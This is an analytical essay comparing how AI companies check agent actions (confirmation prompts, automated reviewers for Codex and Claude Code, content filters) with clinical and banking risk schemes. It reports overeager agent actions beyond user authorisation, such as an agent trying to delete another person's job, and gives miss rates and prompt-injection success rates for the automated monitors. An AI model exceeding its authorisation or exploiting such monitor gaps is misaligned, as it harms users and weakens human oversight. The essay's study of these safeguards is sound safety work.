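OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and read a user's connected files. OpenAI trained it to ask before some actions and refuse others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the results of its tests:

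| Kind of action | What the agent should do | How often it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with outside effects, such as sending an email | Ask the user first | 91.0% |
| Sending high-stakes messages | Ask the user first | 99.9% |
| Completing a payment, or changing who can see a document | Ask the user first | 100.0% |
| Gambling and other banned financial activities | Refuse | 97.0% |
| High-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts | Refuse | 89.0% |

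OpenAI considers the 91 percent an underestimate because of limitations in the test.

The figures for asking show how often the agent asked, not how often users noticed a mistake. Suppose the agent asks before 99.9 percent of important emails, and users catch a third of the faulty ones, as the doctors reviewing draft replies did:

0.999 × 1/3 = about 33 percent

The agent also decides when to ask the user for confirmation. If it mistakes a "Pay now" button for a link to the next page, that one error causes both the purchase and the missing confirmation. A second safeguard, watch mode, partly addresses this by pausing the agent on sensitive sites, such as email and banking, whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

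ChatGPT now lets users choose how much to approve when it works with other apps. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the settings range from asking before everything to asking before nothing. Settings in between let ChatGPT read or take low-risk actions without asking. An action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. An employer's policy can override the user's choice, and ChatGPT may deny some actions. But within those limits, a user who is tired of prompts can reduce the checking even though an error could still do as much harm.

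OpenAI's newer agents, called Dots, keep working between conversations. Users define what a dot may do alone, and OpenAI adds a separate check before it acts, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026). Purchases have a stricter rule. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies who approved the order, but that person may not have read it. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

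Google took a similar approach with its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model in October 2025. A separate safety service assesses each action before it happens and can require the user's confirmation. Developers can also tell the agent to refuse certain high-stakes actions or ask the user first. Google's examples of risky actions include compromising a system's security and controlling medical devices. The developer's software has to show the confirmation request, so this check depends partly on the developer.

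### Automatic reviewers for coding agents

Coding agents can ask for hundreds of approvals a day, so OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model give most of them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains the system for its agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the one for Claude Code:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Permitted actions inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer | Reading and searching; editing files in the project folder |
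| Review by a model | Requests to leave the sandbox, for instance to use the network | Most other actions, including system commands and web requests |
| Main reasons to block | Leaking private data, hunting for passwords, weakening security, irreversible damage | The same, plus skipping safety checks or affecting other people's work |
| When a person steps in | Approvals for controlling desktop apps; some blocked actions | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session; some other blocked actions |

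Codex's reviewer also uses a scale similar to integrity levels. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) lists four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical ones.

The user's consent changes which actions the reviewer allows, whereas a carmaker couldn't lower an ASIL by asking the driver to accept the risk. Relying on consent makes sense when users delete their own files, but they can't consent for colleagues whose work is on the same server.

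These systems grade what an action could do to files, data and other people, not whether the agent's code is correct. The faulty parking function that mixed up metres per second and kilometres per hour would need no review in Claude Code, because writing it only edits a project file, though the carmaker would still need all its usual tests. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can inspect them later through version control.

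The two reviewers also receive different evidence. Codex's reviewer typically receives the agent's messages to the user and the results of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning. Claude Code's receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because Anthropic worried that the agent's explanations could lead the reviewer to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool results, the reviewer did worse. Leaving them out removes one possible common cause of failure, but it also removes evidence the reviewer sometimes needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

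### How many dangerous actions get through

Both companies publish miss rates. Many of the tests concern overeager actions, where an agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested Codex's reviewer on artificial cases. Anthropic tested an early version of its reviewer on both real and artificial cases, and later compared its system with people, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports:

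| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, early version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code, early version | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| Paid human testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86.4% |

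The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17 percent also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because of file edits that the reviewer never received.

The early Claude Code results show how Anthropic chose between missed dangers and false alarms. Its reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter looks at every action that needs review, then a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged:

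| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of 21 but multiplies misses by about 2.6. This may be a good trade for ordinary coding, but a functional safety engineer would first decide how many misses are tolerable given the possible harm, then look for the setting with the fewest false alarms.

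In the comparison with people, each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which Anthropic swapped one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the automatic reviewer blocked 937. The reviewer stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. It follows that both missed 110:

1,053 − 137 blocked by both − 800 − 6 = 110

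Adding human approval to the automatic reviewer would therefore have cut misses only from 116 to 110. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers might do better. But the testers blocked only about 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, compared with 17 percent early in a session, which suggests that frequent approval requests make people less careful.

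Another of Anthropic's results is weaker than it looks. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attacks through hidden instructions succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. If the 720 attempts had been independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack success rate against Claude at about 0.4 percent. But they were 72 scenarios repeated 10 times, so the bound could be as high as 4 percent.

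A check's coverage can also fall as the model improves. In OpenAI's tests of models using a computer, reported by the developer site Tenten, Auto-review reduced the rate of unintended behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol from 22.0 to 4.3 percent, a drop of about 80 percent. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 2.4 to 1.8 percent, a drop of 25 percent. Astra is still much safer overall, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to recognise. A company that assumed Auto-review would miss 20 percent of Astra's errors, as it did with Sol, would expect a rate of 0.5 percent after review, less than a third of the reported 1.8 percent.

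### Filters for a few severe subjects

AI companies also screen models' answers for help with biological weapons and a few other extreme dangers. In early 2025, Anthropic tested such filters on 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by about 24 percent, which helps explain why companies don't screen every subject this way.

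The hospital's checks are meant to stop wrong answers, while these filters block content such as instructions for making a weapon, which are more dangerous if they are right. A filter for biological weapons would let a tenfold overdose through, because the dose has nothing to do with weapons.

The decision to use such filters usually depends on a grade for the whole model. Under frontier safety frameworks, companies test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's threshold for High biological capability was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold. Safety engineers make a similar choice when they are unsure how to rate a hazard and give it the higher rating.

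OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting stored copies of the model and restricting its early internal use. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's work with tools for customers, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

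The grade is therefore the same whether Astra plans a canteen menu or suggests a drug dose. This is reasonable for the danger the framework addresses, since someone who stole the model could use it for anything. It is like grading a chemical plant by how much explosive gas it stores, rather than grading the shut-off that keeps the pressure down. But a hospital can't use the grade to decide which outputs a pharmacist should read, because even a model with no dangerous abilities could suggest a fatal dose.

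### AI scribes in the NHS

England's clinical safety standards would be a closer match for the hospital. Suppliers of health software follow DCB0129, and organisations that use the software follow DCB0160. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes applies both standards to them.

Suppose the hospital wants to use a scribe that sometimes leaves allergies out of its notes. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, leads the work. The team records the missing allergy in a hazard log, rates its severity and likelihood on five-step scales, and combines them into a risk grade from 1 to 5. The team then adds controls, such as a comparison with the pharmacy's record, and rates the risk again. Grade 5 is unacceptable, while grades 1 and 2 are generally acceptable. The team then writes a safety case.

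This is much like carmakers' hazard analysis, and it considers each use separately. It differs mainly in how the team chooses and credits the controls. Unlike an ASIL, the NHS risk grade doesn't determine how rigorously engineers must develop and test the comparison program.

The second rating is also easy to get wrong. A team might list "the doctor reviews the note" as a control and lower the likelihood rating by one or two steps. If the doctor catches a third of the missing allergies, a rate of 3 in 1,000 falls to 2 in 1,000. If each step covers a factor of ten, that change is too small to justify lowering the rating by even one step.

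### Models in US banks

Banks have long had formal rules for checking their models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued influential guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to list their models, have people with some independence from the developers and users validate them, and compare predictions with what happened. Banks were to do more of this work for models that were complex or had a large effect on the business.

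This importance rating resembles severity combined with exposure, because it is based on both what depends on a model and how widely the bank uses it. But a HAZOP team would trace each possible error to a hazardous event, and a bank could follow the guidance without doing so.

The 2011 guidance was stricter about independence than the NHS standards. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in approving it and have enough influence to get it changed. A hospital's clinical safety officer, by contrast, may know the ward well but report to the manager who bought the AI scribe.

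However, its definition of a model required a quantitative output, so it fits language models poorly. A program that scores loan applicants clearly met the definition, but a language model that writes letters explaining why the bank refused a loan might not have. A false reason in such a letter could stop an applicant from correcting a mistake in their credit record. A bank that followed the definition literally could validate the scoring program thoroughly and hardly check the letters.

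### How these schemes compare with the full procedure

| | Agent actions | Severe-subject filters and frontier frameworks | NHS standards | 2011 bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the grade | One action | The whole model | Each hazard | Each model, by its importance |
| Who sets it | The AI company; users and employers adjust the checking | The AI company | The supplier and the hospital | The bank |
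| What follows | No review, automatic review, approval or refusal | Filters, monitoring and tighter security | Controls for each hazard | More or less thorough validation |
| Limit that has to be met | No tolerable error rate | A capability threshold | An acceptable risk grade | Limits the bank chooses |
| Evidence that the checks work | Miss rates for some checks | Test results for some filters | A safety case, which may lack measured detection rates | Comparison of predictions with outcomes |
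| Independence | A separate reviewer, often a model from the same company | Mostly company staff, with some outside testers | A clinician, who may work for the supplier or hospital | Validators with some separation from developers and users |

All of these schemes require stronger checks or safeguards where the stakes are higher, which is the central idea of integrity levels. The agent schemes even include a published, measured miss rate, which many hospitals lack, but they don't set a maximum for it in advance. Anthropic writes of its early reviewer, "Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what you're comparing against." The reviewer was a clear improvement for users who had switched off all approvals, but arguably a step back for anyone who had checked every action carefully.

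Comparing a new system with the one it replaces is a respectable method. European railway engineers have a principle that a new system should be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. But the baseline here is people who miss 86 percent of dangerous commands, and a reviewer that does better than they do could still be far too weak for a hospital's ordering system.

An absolute target would give the company something to design for. Suppose that one reviewed action in 10,000 would irreversibly destroy somebody's data, and the company will tolerate one such loss per million actions. The reviewer then needs 99 percent coverage. With 89 percent coverage, the result is:

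1/10,000 × 0.11 = 11 losses per million actions

The company could improve the reviewer, train the agent to attempt fewer deletions, or keep backups so that most deletions can be undone. Without a target, it cannot tell whether it has done enough.

Anthropic has a detailed severity scale, from 0 for a change that anyone can easily undo to 10 for permanent harm to a whole company. It used the scale to grade past sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic could also use the scale to set a maximum miss rate for each level in advance, which would bring the scheme much closer to functional safety.

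### The case for lighter checks

The best argument against stricter checks is that people turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approvals disabled, according to Anthropic, and nearly half of active users of its command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything. Suppose a strict check catches 99 percent of dangerous actions but half of users switch it off, while a lighter one catches 89 percent and only 5 percent switch it off:

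strict: 0.99 × 0.50 = about 50 percent

lighter: 0.89 × 0.95 = about 85 percent

When OpenAI trained a model to review code, it accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms, because users bypass checks that are slow or noisy. A hospital has more control than a software company because it can make its dose check impossible to skip.

Lighter checks also save a lot of time. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the denied cases, so only 3 actions reached a person. At Meta, code changes per developer rose by 51 percent while the capacity to review them stayed flat, according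 to *RADAR at Meta* (2026). Meta's system approves low-risk changes automatically and sends high-risk ones to human reviewers.

Many mistakes are also easy to reverse. If an agent ruins a file in a project with version control, the developer can restore it in seconds, so checking every edit beforehand would take more time than it saved. In functional safety terms, the severity is low enough for ordinary quality management. This argument doesn't apply to a payment, a sent email or a drug that a nurse has already given.

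Companies can also learn from mistakes instead of predicting them all. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents and bases examples of what to block on it. In one incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. An analyst using guide words might have found this hazard under "other than", but the log records it happening. Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research attack the reviewer with artificial cases, and used the results to improve it. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, although on new attacks the improved version missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version caught.

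Learning this way works when errors are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to survive. A software company can collect 52 overeager actions and use them to write better rules. A hospital can't wait for overdoses to accumulate, so it has to rely on near misses, planted errors and hazard analysis.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its usage data suggest that reviewing a plan before work starts is a better way to do this than approving every command. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, but only 3 percent of requests to approve a single action. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the figures suggest that people pay more attention to one important decision than to a long series of small ones.
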